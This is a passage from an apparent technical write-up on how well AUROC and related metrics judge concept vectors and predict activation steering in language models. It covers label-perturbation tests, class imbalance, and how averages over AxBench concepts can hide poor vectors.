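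With 36 examples of the concept and five hard negatives, an AUROC of 0.856 has a standard error of about 0.07 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. This is too imprecise to judge a single vector, but averaging over ten concepts reduces the standard error to about 0.02, so the oracle's lower score is probably not just sampling error. HARP beat the SAE on both ordinary AUROC and AUROC on hard negatives, so it remains unclear whether the hard-negative version predicts steering better.

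### Adding and removing labels

So far the comparisons have asked whether AUROC predicts steering. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, ask whether a metric can tell a correct description of a neuron or direction from one that is too narrow or too broad. They start with a unit and the labels of the concept that best describes it, then change the labels in two ways:

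- In the missing labels test, they remove half of the positive labels at random, as if the description had become too narrow.
- In the extra labels test, they add positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, as if the description had become too broad.

A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows the share of units in vision and language models for which the score fell by more than 0.001. Passing also requires good results on simulated neurons, with a share above 90% in every test.

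| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| AUROC, with labels as the truth | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fail |
| AUROC, with activations as the truth | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Difference between mean activations | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
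| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

The AUROC used to judge concept vectors treats the labels as the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues call this version "inverse AUC". It nearly always detects extra labels but often fails to detect missing ones. The version they call "AUC" has the opposite weakness. They advise against relying on any failing metric alone. The cosine in this table compares a list of activations with a list of labels, so it doesn't measure the angle between two directions.

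Class imbalance can keep AUROC high even when a vector's label is too narrow. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs show animals, 50 of which are dogs, and a vector gives every animal the same high score and everything else the same low score. If someone labels the vector "dog", each dog photograph ties with the 50 photographs of other animals and outranks the remaining 9,900. The AUROC is 0.9975, barely below the 1 for "animal". F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls from 1 to 0.67 because half of the high-scoring photographs don't show dogs, and the correlation between scores and labels falls from 1 to 0.71.

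For a unit that responds perfectly to a concept present in a fraction π of the inputs, removing half of the labels lowers AUROC by

π / (4 − 2π)

When half of the inputs have the concept, the drop is 0.17, which is easy to notice. When 1% have it, the drop is 0.0025, and below about 0.4% the drop is smaller than the test's threshold of 0.001. Doubling the labels instead lowers AUROC to 0.75 whatever the prevalence, because half of the labelled examples then score no higher than the negatives. Researchers often test concept vectors on balanced sets, where missing labels would noticeably lower AUROC. But a balanced set of dogs and random photographs can still contain so few other animals that the animal vector would again look like a dog vector. Adding other animals as hard negatives addresses this.

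Oikarinen and colleagues also scored correct and incorrect descriptions of units with known functions, such as neurons in a network's output layer. They measured how consistently each metric ranked the correct unit-description pairs first, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0. Correlation scored 0.88, and AUROC with labels as the truth scored 0.76.

Switching to correlation would improve the choice of a description, but it still wouldn't measure how close a vector is to the true direction. With equal Gaussian scatter and a fixed prevalence, the correlation between a vector's scores and the labels depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio that also determines AUROC. In the lighting example with balanced classes, the correlation is 0.80 for the true direction and 0.91 for Fisher's vector. F1 at its best cut-off is also higher for Fisher's vector.

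### What averages hide

Averaging over many concepts makes comparisons between methods precise. For one AxBench concept, an AUROC of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.03, while the average over 500 concepts has a standard error of about 0.001. But as with the CelebA attributes, an average can hide bad vectors. If 30 of the 500 vectors had an AUROC of 0.5 and the others 0.97, the average would be 0.942, the same as the average for the difference of means.

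*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares two small trainable additions to Gemma-2-2B on 500 AxBench concepts. Their average steering scores were 0.867 and 0.914. The interval around the difference of 0.047 ran from 0.021 to 0.072, so the second is very likely better on average. If this is a 95% interval and the concepts are independent, the difference for a single concept has a standard deviation of about 0.29. If these differences are also roughly normally distributed, the first would score higher on about 44% of the concepts, though noise in the ratings would cause some of these reversals.

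An average can also rise because the set of concepts has changed. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports averages over only the concepts for which every method produced text above a minimum quality. Raising that minimum increased the average improvement from steering with principal components from 96% to 119%, because the stricter rule excluded concepts that the method handled poorly.

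The rank correlation of 0.33 compares nine methods, each averaged over many concepts, whereas researchers usually need to compare vectors for the same concept. Someone who monitors AUROC while adjusting a necktie vector, for example, needs to know whether necktie vectors with higher AUROC are better. The correlation across methods could be positive even if AUROC and steering were negatively related among the vectors for every concept, for instance because good training data raises both scores for some methods.

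SAE-A comes closest to the researcher's question because it chooses among thousands of features for each concept, but AxBench reports the result only for the feature it selects. A fuller test would score many candidate vectors for the same concept on both tasks and compute the correlation within each concept. It would need more than five steering instructions per concept, because ratings from only five are too noisy. This test would show whether AUROC predicts steering, but measuring directional correctness would also require a reference direction, which AxBench doesn't have.
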